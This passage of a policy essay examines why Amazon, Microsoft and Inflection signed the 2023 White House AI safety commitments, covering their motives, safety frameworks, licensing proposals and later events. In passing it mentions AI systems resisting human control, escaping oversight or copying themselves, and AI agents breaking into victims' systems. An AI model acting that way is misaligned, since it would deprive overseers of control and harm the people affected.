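Amazon accurately said that the commitments covered future models more powerful overall than any yet released. But the products it cited as proof of good practice all fell outside that scope. CodeWhisperer, an assistant for programmers, scanned code for security flaws. Titan filtered out hate speech, profanity and violence, and a tool called SageMaker Clarify measured bias. Amazon also pointed to its AI Service Cards, launched in 2022, which describe the intended uses and limitations of AWS services for customers. This may have been good work, but it could not show whether Amazon would keep its promises about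 models that did not exist yet.

Amazon said little about catastrophic risk. Its summary of the commitments mentioned red-teaming for "national security concerns, such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas", and sharing information about dangerous capabilities. It omitted self-copying and control of physical systems, both of which the White House text listed for testers to consider. Amazon did not endorse the warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic, or mock them as Clegg had that week.

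A week later Amazon described the pledge as consistent with its approach. The risks it named included summaries that don't match the original document, models that treat groups of people differently, and failures to protect customers' prompts. A bank or an insurer would ask about these before buying. Amazon wrote that it wanted to build trust "among customers and the broader public".

### What a cloud company could gain

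Businesses and governments have to trust a cloud company because they hand over their data and cannot inspect most of what happens to it. A hospital that wants to use an AI model must also satisfy its own lawyers and regulators, and a promise made at the White House could help it do so. Amazon never said it signed to reassure such buyers, so this motive is an inference. But it did write about customers' trust, and it soon used the pledge commercially. In September 2023, Amazon and Anthropic cited the pledge in a press release about their new partnership. The release also included testimonials from an asset manager and a legal publisher.

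A single American standard, especially one that other countries accepted, would also be cheaper for AWS than many different ones. AWS had data centres in 32 geographic regions in 2023, and every new national rule on testing or documentation could mean repeating similar work. Amazon came close to making this argument after signing, when it joined a consortium attached to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body for testing AI. It praised the White House commitments as flexible and asked for "interoperable" ways of measuring safety, meaning ones that work across different systems of rules. The saving is a likely motive, but Amazon did not mention compliance costs in that statement or give them as a reason when it signed in July.

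The text also left most of the work, such as red-teaming and public reports, to the companies that build models. Of the five outside developers in Bedrock's autumn catalogue, Anthropic and Meta signed in July, Cohere and Stability AI signed in September, and AI21 Labs never signed. AWS could therefore sell models from outside developers, most of which had made their own pledges to the government. Amazon did not present this as an advantage, and it did not say whether it would test powerful models that it only hosted.

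The commitments also omitted the kind of rule that would have affected AWS most, a know-your-customer rule. Such a rule, borrowed from banking, would make cloud companies verify who rents their computing power. Microsoft was already proposing licences for the data centres that ran the most powerful models. Amazon had an obvious interest in something milder, but there is no public evidence that it signed to prevent such rules.

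Amazon may have used such bland language because it sold other companies' models. One of its suppliers, Anthropic, warned of catastrophe, while another, Meta, ridiculed such warnings. Amazon could describe safety as accuracy, privacy and security without offending either supplier, and most of its customers cared about those things anyway.

### The investment in Anthropic

Two months after the White House event, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake. Anthropic made AWS its primary cloud provider and planned to run most of its work there. It also agreed to train and run future models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips. AWS customers would get long-term access to new versions of Claude through Bedrock, and early access to some features for adapting Claude to their own data.

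Amazon acquired a share in Anthropic, a frontier developer, without building a frontier model itself, and could expect to earn back some of its money in computing fees. It also had a new reason to care about regulation, because a rule that delayed Anthropic's models would hurt Amazon as both an investor and a seller of computing. A rule that favoured developers with a reputation for caution might help it.

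In the press release, the companies described the White House commitments as a continuation of work they were already doing. They also made safety a selling point, reporting that customers found Claude much less likely than other models to produce harmful outputs. This matters commercially because businesses don't want a customer-service assistant that insults people. Preventing such outputs is a different problem from preventing a future model from helping someone make a pathogen, although the same developer may work on both.

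The release gave no date for the start of the two companies' negotiations. This is speculation, but if they were already talking in July, Amazon had another reason to appear beside Anthropic's chief executive at the White House. Sherwood News reported in *Amazon's AI plans* that by December 2024 Amazon had doubled its investment to $8 billion and was building a huge cluster of Trainium2 machines to train Anthropic's next model.

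### What Amazon told the British government

Before its November 2023 summit, the British government asked companies how they managed increasingly capable models, including under what conditions they would consider it unsafe to keep deploying or developing them. Amazon named no such conditions. It said it compared Titan with a baseline, such as what a malicious person could do with internet access alone, and had found no added safety risk. It also argued that scientists still had no shared way to define and measure a "capability", and that a more capable model was not necessarily more dangerous.

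Those were reasonable points in 2023, and Amazon was probably right about Titan. But the company did have a rule for stopping launches over dangers it knew well. It wrote in the same submission that AWS reviewed the security of every new product, and that staff had to deal with every significant security risk before launch. It described no equivalent rule for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

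Amazon also said that Bedrock used automated classifiers to check prompts and answers for harmful content and look for recurring patterns, and that AWS could suspend customers who kept breaking its rules. Bedrock did not store prompts or answers, and no human reviewed them during this process. Many business customers want that confidentiality, but it prevents investigators from rereading a series of questions that each look harmless and together amount to a dangerous project. A cloud company that promises its customers privacy has a commercial reason not to watch them too closely, and the White House commitments did not require close monitoring.

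### Amazon's account after a year

In July 2024 David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel and head of global public policy, wrote for Amazon about the pledge's first year. He called fears that AI might fall into the wrong hands or that companies might deploy it irresponsibly "understandable yet still largely abstract". This is the closest Amazon came to Meta's scepticism, though Zapolsky was far more polite. He credited the pledge with starting a consensus between government and business, and called for "global alignment" on responsible AI to protect American prosperity and security.

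Zapolsky cited more than 70 features for responsible AI, more than 500 papers and blog posts, and more than ten AI Service Cards as evidence of progress. Amazon had also put invisible watermarks into its image generator, which corresponds directly to the promise on labelling. The other figures are harder to interpret, because readers cannot tell from a count of papers whether Amazon tested a powerful model for dangerous abilities, or what it would have done if it had found any.

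The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted binding safety laws, replied on 1 August 2024 in *Assessing Amazon's Call for 'Global Responsible AI Policies'*. It welcomed the watermarks but asked what Amazon's commitment to responsible deployment consisted of. It argued that living up to a commitment is harder than issuing a statement and calling it one, and said shareholders generally reward executives for raising dividends, not for keeping informal promises. The group wanted Congress to set minimum standards with financial penalties, and outside evaluators to judge whether companies met them. It said Amazon's experts could help write the standards, but Amazon should not be the only judge of its own conduct.

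This criticism fits Amazon's statements well. Amazon had described the promises as things it was already doing, so outsiders could not tell what signing had changed. The point about shareholders is only partly right. AWS's customers pay for security and reliability, so Amazon's shareholders benefit when it keeps promises of that kind. They have much less reason to reward expensive tests for dangers that no customer has asked about, and Amazon had said less about those tests than about any other part of the pledge.

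### Safety rules for Amazon's own models

Amazon eventually answered the British government's question by writing a Frontier Model Safety Framework. METR (2025), a research organization that evaluates AI models, listed it in March 2025 among a dozen similar policies. Amazon linked the framework to commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, so the White House pledge was at most an indirect cause of the framework.

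Amazon's framework set three thresholds. A model would cross the first if it could guide a non-expert through reliably making and using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It would cross the second if it enabled a moderately skilled hacker to find valuable new security flaws and automate attacks on them, and the third if it could entirely replace human researchers in developing AI that poses severe risks. Amazon promised not to deploy a model that crossed a threshold until the model had adequate safeguards and senior leaders had approved them. The framework set no threshold for a model that resists human control.

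These rules are far more specific than anything Amazon offered in 2023. But they cover only frontier models "developed by Amazon", so they exclude any model that AWS hosts for someone else, however capable it is. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, its report under a G7 code of conduct, has a similar limit. It describes Amazon as both a developer and a deployer but covers only the company's own Nova models.

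The gap matters less for Claude, because Anthropic has its own safety policy, than for models whose developers have a weak policy or none. In December 2025 AWS announced 18 more open-weight models on Bedrock, from suppliers including Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers Kimi, MiniMax and Qwen. People could already get open-weight models elsewhere, so AWS mainly added convenience and computing power. But both make a dangerous model easier to use, and Amazon's thresholds did not apply to that part of its business.

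### A host with a model of its own

Amazon's attempts to become a leading developer have been uneven. It introduced the Nova models in December 2024, and a year later Amazon (2025) announced four more and a service that let customers mix their own data into Nova's training. By July 2026 it was winding down most of the Nova models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* that the company had closed its AGI Lab and moved its resources into a single new effort, Frontier Model Research, under the roboticist Pieter Abbeel.

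On 1 December 2026, that group released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters. It was built for programming and long office tasks. Amazon (2026) reported that Ergo solved 65.4% of the problems on an internal software-engineering test, compared with 58.6% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 85.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 80.8%. KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) reports that Kimi did better than Ergo on several public tests and on an independent index, where Kimi scored 47 and Ergo 38. Amazon released Ergo under its own licence, which is fairly generous but is not open source.

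Hosting is still the larger part of Amazon's role in AI. *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) describes the company's main value to the industry since ChatGPT as running data centres for companies such as Anthropic. Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri told Herrera that Amazon often builds its own versions of services it sells for others, and that Ergo "keeps them in the model game" without overtaking anyone. Ergo also gives AWS a non-Chinese open-weight model to offer alongside the Chinese ones. The same week, AWS announced that Bedrock would carry OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber (クラウド Watch, *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表*, 2026).

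The model-specific White House commitments may not have applied even to Ergo. If the July threshold rose as the industry advanced, Ergo was below it. The September wording would have covered Ergo, but the White House wrote it for eight other companies.

Amazon's own framework sets a stricter test. As with Muse Spark, some safeguards work only while the company runs the model, so Amazon could release Ergo's weights under its rules only if it judged the model below the thresholds or trusted protections that would still work after the weights were downloaded. Amazon said it opened the weights because customers wanted control over their AI. Some customers will run Ergo on their own hardware, but AWS can earn money from any who rent its machines to run it, just as it does when they choose Claude or a Chinese model.

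## Why did Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, promise more than it was asked?

Microsoft, like Amazon, sold other companies' models through its cloud, but in 2023 it depended heavily on one supplier, OpenAI, in which it had been investing since 2019. OpenAI developed its new models on supercomputers in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft sold businesses access to the models through the Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft also built them into its own products. Bing Chat, a chatbot attached to its search engine, ran partly on GPT-4. If Bing Chat made up a fact or insulted someone, most users would blame Microsoft, although OpenAI had trained the model.

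On 21 July 2023 Microsoft accepted all the White House commitments and published a longer list of its own. *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* described the extra promises as a way to put the principles of safety, security and trust into practice. Some went well beyond the White House text, including support for a law that would require Microsoft and its competitors to have government licences.

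### The fourteen promises

Microsoft dated its list 19 July, two days before the ceremony. In the document, *Voluntary Commitments by Microsoft to Advance Responsible AI Innovation*, Microsoft (2023) promised to:

1. test its AI systems before and after release, using red-teamers independent of the product team for high-risk systems;
2. join other leading developers in a forum that would work on standards for evaluating safety and security;
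3. attach a record of origin to AI-made audio and visual content;
4. follow the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards agency NIST, and confirm to customers that it was doing so;
5. design high-risk models and applications to stay reliable and under human control;
6. find and reduce cybersecurity risks in its AI products;
7. take part in an exchange of information about threats to highly capable models;
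8. support a licensing regime for highly capable models;
9. support a know-your-customer rule for AI services;
10. tell people when they are dealing with AI, and document what its systems can and cannot do;
11. spend more on giving academics access to its own models and OpenAI's;
12. explore a pilot project for a national AI research resource with the National Science Foundation;
13. publish an annual report on how it manages AI;
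14. support a public national registry of high-risk AI systems.

About half of Microsoft's own commitments overlap with the White House ones. Where they do, Microsoft was often more specific, and it did not limit itself to future models. For example, it expected to finish the engineering needed to label pictures from Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator, both already on the market, by the end of 2023. It also promised to encrypt model weights in storage and in transit, and to update the White House by the end of the year on the safety standards it was working on with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum days later.

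Several promises required little extra work because Microsoft was already doing what they described. It had helped to develop the NIST framework, and its internal rules matched the framework closely. It also suggested that federal agencies buy AI for critical decisions only from suppliers that declared they met a minimum standard based on the framework. Such a rule would have suited Microsoft, though a signed declaration is about the least it could have required of smaller competitors.

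In promises 8, 9 and 14, Microsoft committed only to support measures that the government would have to create. It could keep these promises by writing papers and sending witnesses to Congress, even if the government never adopted the measures. Still, publicly asking for rules on its own business carried some risk, because Congress might have passed them.

### Who would test OpenAI's models

Microsoft promised the most rigorous testing for models it did not yet have. If it trained a new, highly capable model itself, it would write a safety plan before training began. One or more outside experts would red-team the model for dangerous capabilities before its release, and Microsoft would share a summary of the results with "key stakeholders".

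For OpenAI's models, Microsoft promised to refer its customers to whatever red-teaming results OpenAI made available. It would also rely on OpenAI's system cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and test results. Microsoft's own documentation would explain how to use the models well.

Microsoft had a third arrangement for high-risk applications. The testers had to be independent of the team building the product but could work elsewhere in Microsoft, a practice the company said it had borrowed from financial services. For Microsoft's models, independent testers had to come from outside the company.

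Dividing the work this way made sense because OpenAI knew how it had trained GPT-4 and could change the model, while Microsoft knew how its own products used it. Repeating every test would have wasted effort. But customers who bought GPT-4 from Microsoft, one of OpenAI's main investors, received OpenAI's account of its own model, which Microsoft did not promise to check.

Microsoft also helped review the models. In October 2023 it told the British government that it and OpenAI had run a joint Deployment Safety Board since 2021 (Microsoft, 2023). The two companies had agreed on levels of capability that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in a product. The board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. Microsoft then ran a separate safety review of each product.

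For Bing Chat, Microsoft red-teamed the underlying model with OpenAI and then tested the chatbot itself in many rounds. It released the product in stages, filtered harmful answers, linked to sources, and limited the length of conversations because long ones tended to drift. It also turned on a content filter by default when customers ran Meta's Llama 2 models on its platform.

These measures are more substantial than the July promises suggest. But both companies on the joint board stood to gain from a release, and the board brought in outside evaluators only "as appropriate". Microsoft also told the British government to read its answers together with OpenAI's, so anyone wanting to know whether a Microsoft product was safe had to trust both companies.

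### Licences for developers and data centres

The White House commitments did not require any outside group to approve a model before its release, as TTNews' *Amazon, Six Other Companies Commit to AI Safeguards* pointed out in July. Microsoft's licensing plan, first set out in a white paper that May, would have created a new regulator with authority over both the development and release of the most capable models.

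The regulator would first decide which models needed a licence. Microsoft suggested a threshold based either on capability, what a model can do, or on compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. Microsoft thought a capability threshold would probably last longer. That makes sense, since better training methods can produce the same abilities with less compute. But before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much compute it plans to use and cannot be sure what the model will be able to do, so a rule that applied before training would probably have had to rely partly on compute.

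A developer planning to cross the threshold would notify the regulator before starting a large training run. It would then assess the model for dangerous or unexpected abilities, while staff and outside experts tested it at several checkpoints. The conditions of release would depend on how risky the model was and how well users and regulators could manage the remaining danger. After release, the developer would keep monitoring the model.

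Microsoft argued that the regulator could not enforce these rules without licensing data centres too. It noted that anyone with access to a model's weights could easily move them between countries. A data centre is much harder to move or hide.

To get a licence, a data-centre operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly comply with export controls. It would exchange information about threats with developers and the regulator. It could help the regulator confirm that its customers had their own licences, and Microsoft suggested that the operator might report any use of enough computing power for a major training run. If an AI system controlled critical infrastructure such as a power grid, the operator would need its own way to intervene in case the developer's controls failed.

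The know-your-customer rule was part of a wider Microsoft scheme called KY3C, for customer, cloud and content. Developers of powerful models would have to know the cloud their models ran on. In sensitive cases, companies would have to know the identity of the customers they dealt with directly. Videos and recordings made by AI would carry labels to inform the public. Microsoft had not worked out who should collect and keep the customer records. For example, if a startup built an application on GPT-4 and ran it on Azure, the startup, OpenAI and Microsoft would each have known something about how people were using it.

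### Smith's Senate testimony

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, presented the plan to a Senate subcommittee on 12 September 2023, the day the White House announced eight more signatories. In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) supported a legislative framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, that included licences under an independent oversight body. He was proud that Microsoft had gone beyond the White House commitments, but said the risks of the most capable models were too important to leave to "self-regulation alone".

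Smith compared AI with lifts. People feared that the cables would fail until Elisha Otis developed a brake to catch a falling car, and building codes soon required one. Smith wanted a similar law for AI that controlled critical systems such as electricity and traffic. Developers would have to include an off switch, the organisations using the AI would have to prove that the switch worked, and the AI could run only in licensed data centres.

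The testimony was also more explicit about what data-centre licences would mean for other companies. Smith said developers of highly capable models "would have to use licensed AI cloud infrastructure". He acknowledged that licensing could affect open-source models and that Congress needed to consider this carefully, but he offered no solution.

Smith asked for much less new regulation of applications, such as Microsoft's Bing Chat and its assistant for programmers, GitHub Copilot. He argued that the government mainly needed to enforce existing laws, since a bank that used AI to discriminate against mortgage applicants would already be breaking the law. He also thought most models then in use, which did narrow jobs such as translating text, needed no new legislation.

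He hoped other countries would accept American safety evaluations, just as an aircraft can fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. That would save both Microsoft and Amazon money.

### Who would gain from licensing

The best reason to believe that Microsoft was sincerely concerned is that it would have had to obey these rules itself. It would have needed licences for its data centres and for any powerful model it trained, and it might have had to report its own cloud customers to a regulator. Microsoft could have looked responsible without proposing any of this, because accepting the White House text had already put Smith beside the president. It argued for licensing repeatedly between May and October 2023, to the White House, the Senate and the British government. Its safety board with OpenAI was also older than ChatGPT, so its interest in reviewing models before release predated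 the political pressure of 2023.

Yet large established companies can also benefit from rules that bind them, because they can spread the cost of lawyers, testers and security staff over far more revenue than a small rival can. Smith's proposal would have required every frontier developer to use a licensed cloud, and Microsoft was one of the few companies already equipped to run one. A smaller cloud company would have had to pay for security, monitoring and emergency controls before it could compete for the same customers. The regulator would also have depended on the cloud operators for information and enforcement, which would have given Microsoft a lasting role in how the rules worked.

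The plan was an even bigger threat to open weights. Meta could not check everyone who downloaded Llama, so strict know-your-customer rules might have made it impossible to release the weights of any model above the threshold. This would have hurt one of Microsoft's competitors, although Microsoft also hosted Llama 2 and so had some interest in its success.

People have made similar charges about later proposals. When Smith called for tougher rules in October 2026, The Business Index's *Why Microsoft Wants AI Regulated Like a Carton of Milk* (2026) asked whether Microsoft was being noble or "quietly building a moat". Chen's *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (2026) argued that the largest laboratories could absorb compliance costs that would burden smaller competitors. Neither offers evidence of what Microsoft intended in 2023, but the argument about compliance costs also applies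 to its licensing plan.

Microsoft wrote in July 2023 that it wanted to regulate only the few models that were very advanced or moved the frontier, not "the rich ecosystem of AI models that exists today". A startup fine-tuning a small model or a university releasing one would not have needed a licence, and neither would Meta for Llama 2.

This answer works well for small developers. Most companies above the threshold could probably have paid for testers and lawyers, since they could pay for a frontier training run. But the threshold would have protected fewer companies over time, as more of them learned to build powerful models, and it did nothing for smaller cloud companies that wanted to host frontier models. It also exempted existing models, including GPT-4, the model at the centre of Microsoft's business.

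The charge that Microsoft acted out of self-interest is therefore much stronger for the data-centre licences than for the model licences. But someone who sincerely wanted to control dangerous models would also want to license data centres, because training a frontier model requires an enormous amount of specialised hardware in one place. The public evidence does not show whether self-interest or safety mattered more to Microsoft.

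Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI may also have been a motive. Microsoft sold products under its own name that were built on OpenAI's models, and licensing would have put OpenAI under official oversight. A regulator's approval would also have reassured business customers more than a voluntary pledge could. Microsoft did not cite its dependence on OpenAI as a reason, but this motive fits Microsoft better than Google or Meta, which built their own models.

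### Less reliance on OpenAI

Microsoft began to loosen its ties with OpenAI in an October 2025 agreement. Microsoft (2025) announced that it held about 27% of OpenAI's new for-profit company, worth roughly $135 billion, and that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to provide OpenAI's computing. In return, it could pursue artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities) on its own or with other partners.

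The companies amended the deal again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence was no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud provider, which is how Amazon came to offer GPT-6 Cyber. Microsoft remained OpenAI's main cloud partner and a major shareholder, so it still profited from OpenAI's growth even when customers bought the models elsewhere.

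Meanwhile, Microsoft was building replacements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In June 2026 it introduced MAI-Thinking-1, which testers preferred to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (2026). The following month, Stan (2026) reported in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that Microsoft had begun using its own models for some features that had run on OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Ali Farhadi, the head of Microsoft's Superintelligence team, told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that self-sufficiency was a long-term mission.

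On 15 October Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses 80 billion at a time. Mustafa Suleyman, who had represented Inflection at the White House in 2023 and now ran Microsoft's AI business, told staff it was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released that July. Microsoft had trained MAI-Base-2 with a quarter of the computing power, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). The comparison drew on confidential technical information Microsoft had about OpenAI's models, so the two companies were still unusually close for competitors.

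As a result, the 2023 promise of outside testing has become much more important. At first it applied to models Microsoft might train one day, and now it applies to models it is putting into its products. In September 2026 Microsoft also opened a public consultation on a code of conduct for these models, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). It had kept publishing the annual reports from promise 13, and its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) described work on evaluations with government AI safety institutes in the United States and abroad.

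Microsoft has also changed its attitude to other developers' assurances. In 2023 it planned to send customers to OpenAI for the test results on OpenAI's models. In October 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that organisations deploying advanced AI should not simply rely on what model makers tell them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026). Nadella's advice is sounder than the 2023 plan, but it was also easier to give once Microsoft had its own models to sell.

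### Licensing in 2026

The United States still had no licensing law in 2026, and for part of the year Smith sounded less eager for one. In February he told an AI summit in India that companies did not need laws to do the right thing on child safety and the future of work, according to *Microsoft president says AI firms know the right thing to do* (Hersey, 2026). He was not discussing frontier models, so his remarks did not directly contradict his Senate testimony, but he had told the senators that the law should protect children.

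Events that summer gave Brad Smith a new argument for rules. In June, the Trump administration used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over a cybersecurity risk. It then pressed OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6. A June executive order had set up voluntary reviews before release and explicitly avoided formal licensing. Smith told Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, that the government was right to act on the risk Anthropic's model posed but lacked proper tools. He said the country had regulation "without transparent or complete rules" and businesses could not plan.

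Smith said frontier models needed assessment before release, but asked the government not to be "heavy-handed". He was also frank that foreign customers would not buy American AI services unless they were confident the supply would continue. Given its international sales, Microsoft could be better off with a predictable licensing system than with an official who might withdraw a model without warning.

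In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a new voluntary accord at the White House. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) does not list Microsoft among the signatories. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. According to the accord, it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

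Two weeks later Smith told the BBC that such pledges were a good step but no longer enough. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK*, he complained that washing machines and cartons of milk faced more safety rules than AI. He wanted emergency brakes for AI that controlled critical infrastructure or autonomous devices, both at the companies running the models and in the cloud. He also wanted a legal duty to tell victims when an AI agent broke into their systems. He said the biggest issue was whether government evaluators should approve frontier models before release, and cited passenger aircraft certification as a precedent.

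Requiring government approval before release would effectively be licensing. Smith's three measures left out the other main parts of the 2023 plan, such as advance notice of training runs, licences for data centres and know-your-customer rules. Microsoft seems to have kept the principle of licensing but asked for a narrower version.

The narrower version would burden Microsoft more in one respect. In 2023, an approval requirement would have delayed OpenAI's models directly and Microsoft's products only indirectly. By October 2026, it could also have delayed models that Microsoft had trained itself, while the company was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Smith's continued support for it is therefore better evidence of conviction than anything Microsoft promised in 2023. The cloud brakes are more ambiguous evidence, because they would still favour companies that already had the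 data centres and engineers to provide them.

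## Why did Inflection, a young startup, join the largest companies?

Microsoft had invested in two of the July signatories, OpenAI and Inflection AI. In June 2023, three weeks before the White House event, it helped lead a $1.3 billion investment in Inflection, a startup with one product and a few dozen employees. Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, now runs Microsoft's AI business, and most of the staff followed him there in 2024. Inflection kept its name and remained a signatory after losing nearly everyone who could have carried out its pledges.

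### A small company with a large computer

Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, and Hoffman had co-founded LinkedIn. They made Inflection a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. *An Inflection point* (Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan, 2023) gave that purpose as using AI to improve "human well-being and productivity", and conceded that this type of company was only a modest improvement on the usual kind.

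Inflection's product was Pi, a free chatbot launched in May 2023. Suleyman designed it to be a sympathetic listener and did not want it to write software or research reports, according to *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I. unicorn* (Shin and Kahn, 2023). Inflection said the model behind Pi, Inflection-1, did better than GPT-3.5 on a range of tasks, but it trailed GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2.

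Inflection's plans went well beyond Pi. The company said the June investment, from Microsoft, Nvidia, Bill Gates and others, had brought its total funding to $1.525 billion. It was building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which it called the largest AI cluster in the world. Suleyman said this would allow it to train models at least ten times larger than GPT-4. In September, when the company had 40 staff, he told the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that within 18 months Inflection's models would be 100 times larger than the frontier models of the time.

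The White House left Inflection off its list for the May meeting with AI executives. Its reason for including the company in July is unclear, but the planned cluster is a plausible one. The cluster also affected what Inflection was promising, because Inflection-1 was too weak for the five model-specific commitments to apply to it, but a model far larger than GPT-4 would very probably have been covered. Suleyman was telling the public that Inflection would soon be beyond the frontier, at a time when Clegg was insisting that Meta's new model was not at it.

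### The statement of 21 July

Inflection's statement was far more alarmed than Amazon's or Meta's. Inflection AI's *The precautionary principle* (2023) warned that within a decade, without guardrails and technical advances, AI might become better than people "at every conceivable cognitive task". It described keeping such systems "under meaningful human control" as the great challenge. Amazon's summary of the commitments had not mentioned loss of control, and Meta's Nick Clegg had ridiculed the idea that week.

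Inflection called the announcement "a small but positive first step" and hoped the voluntary measures would lead to comprehensive regulation. It complained that work on AI safety had been confined to meetings, academic journals and Twitter threads, with too little practical progress. It also asked for a legal ban on using AI and chatbots in electioneering, which the White House text did not mention, and wanted work on protecting elections to start before the 2024 campaign.

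In describing its commitments, Inflection said its safety team already tested its models continuously and that it published a list of Pi's known limitations. It also said it would share important findings about dangerous capabilities with companies and governments, and that a paper on the safety of its systems was coming.

Two months later Suleyman seemed to contradict the statement. Fortune (2023) quoted him calling talk of existential risk "a completely bonkers distraction" from more practical issues such as privacy, bias and online moderation. In a fuller explanation to 80,000 Hours, he said he expected people to misuse AI long before any AI escaped human control, and saw no evidence that companies needed to slow down yet. But he gave "a nontrivial percentage" to some kind of existential threat within a decade, and wanted ten times as many people working on misalignment, the problem of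 AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

He said he objected mainly to how people talked about these dangers in public. Officials who heard about superintelligence tended to dismiss the whole subject as speculation, whereas national security staff took misuse seriously. By that reasoning, the July statement was bad tactics because it opened with machines that outthink people, which is slight evidence that it was sincere. But a startup that warns of machines surpassing humanity is also telling investors that it is building something momentous.

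### The chip proposal

Suleyman soon told the Financial Times that the United States should require every buyer of Nvidia chips to accept at least the White House commitments, and probably more (Gordon, 2023, *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint' to force adoption*). Almost every company training a large model needed these chips, and Nvidia was American, so Washington could use it to impose conditions on developers anywhere in the world. Suleyman put the odds of Congress passing AI legislation at "very low", which may be why he looked for another route.

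The government already restricted which chips Nvidia could sell to China, so attaching conditions to chip sales was plausible. But the White House commitments would have made poor conditions because they were narrow and carried no penalties. A bank or university could have signed them, bought its chips and carried on as before. Microsoft's plan for licensed data centres would at least have let a regulator find out what customers were doing with the hardware. The chip proposal needed something similar, and Suleyman's remark that buyers should probably accept more than the July commitments suggests that he knew this.

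Inflection had already signed, so the rule would have required nothing new of it while extending the same promises to its rivals. But Nvidia, an investor in Inflection and its most important supplier, might not have wanted Washington to use its products as leverage, so a founder thinking only of the company's interests would probably have kept quiet. Nvidia declined to comment on the idea.

### Conviction, status and advantage

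One reason to think Inflection joined out of conviction is that Suleyman had worked on AI oversight for years before he founded the company. He told 80,000 Hours that he spent much of his decade at DeepMind trying to give outsiders some oversight of its work. DeepMind's founders made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale to Google. Later he helped set up an external ethics council with nine members, which collapsed within a week of its announcement after protests over one of them. He also tried to turn DeepMind into a separate company with a legal duty to consider the wider public, but Google's parent company backed out. In May 2023, before the pledges, he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

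Recognition is the motive Suleyman came closest to stating. An invitation to the White House event was an achievement for Inflection, whereas Google would have been embarrassed to miss it. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Inflection was speeding up a race that Suleyman said he feared. Suleyman replied that others would build the models anyway, and cited the event as proof of what taking part could achieve. Because Inflection was "at the table" as one of seven companies, he said, it could help put ethics and safety at the forefront of the discussion. The July statement also claimed equal standing for Inflection by describing it as joining "other major AI labs", meaning companies such as Google and Microsoft.

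Appearing beside the president could also have helped Inflection attract investors and recruits, though there is no direct evidence that it signed for this reason. Inflection had already closed its June funding round, but it would have needed more money to train ever larger models. It also had to compete for engineers with companies that could offer very high pay. Some of the people it wanted cared about safety, and the appearance would have reassured them that a 40-person company making a friendly chatbot was a serious place to work.

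There is better evidence that Inflection wanted to bind its competitors, because Suleyman kept asking for rules that Inflection could easily meet. When Wiblin asked which commitments should become law, he named audits of the size of each company's latest model, limits on help with weapons, and a declaration that people should not use AI models for electioneering. Only the weapons limits resembled anything in the White House text. Inflection already published its computing power. It had also chosen not to let other developers build on its model through an API, so political consultants could not use it to mass-produce campaign material. OpenAI sold that kind of access and would have had to police thousands of customers.

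In October 2023 Inflection backed a G7 code of conduct on similar grounds. In *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct for developing advanced AI systems*, the company said it was crucial that the code built on promises like those made at the White House and ensured that they applied globally. A company would have wanted this if it feared reckless developers abroad or did not want them to undercut it.

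Suleyman wanted limits on releasing the weights of future frontier models because he thought these models could give small groups the destructive power of states. He acknowledged that such limits would also protect Inflection, which had raised over a billion dollars to build its own models, and called his position "a bit of a total conflict of interest". He thought Meta's release of Llama 2 had not materially increased the danger and was even a good thing. The limits he wanted were for models perhaps a hundred to ten thousand times larger.

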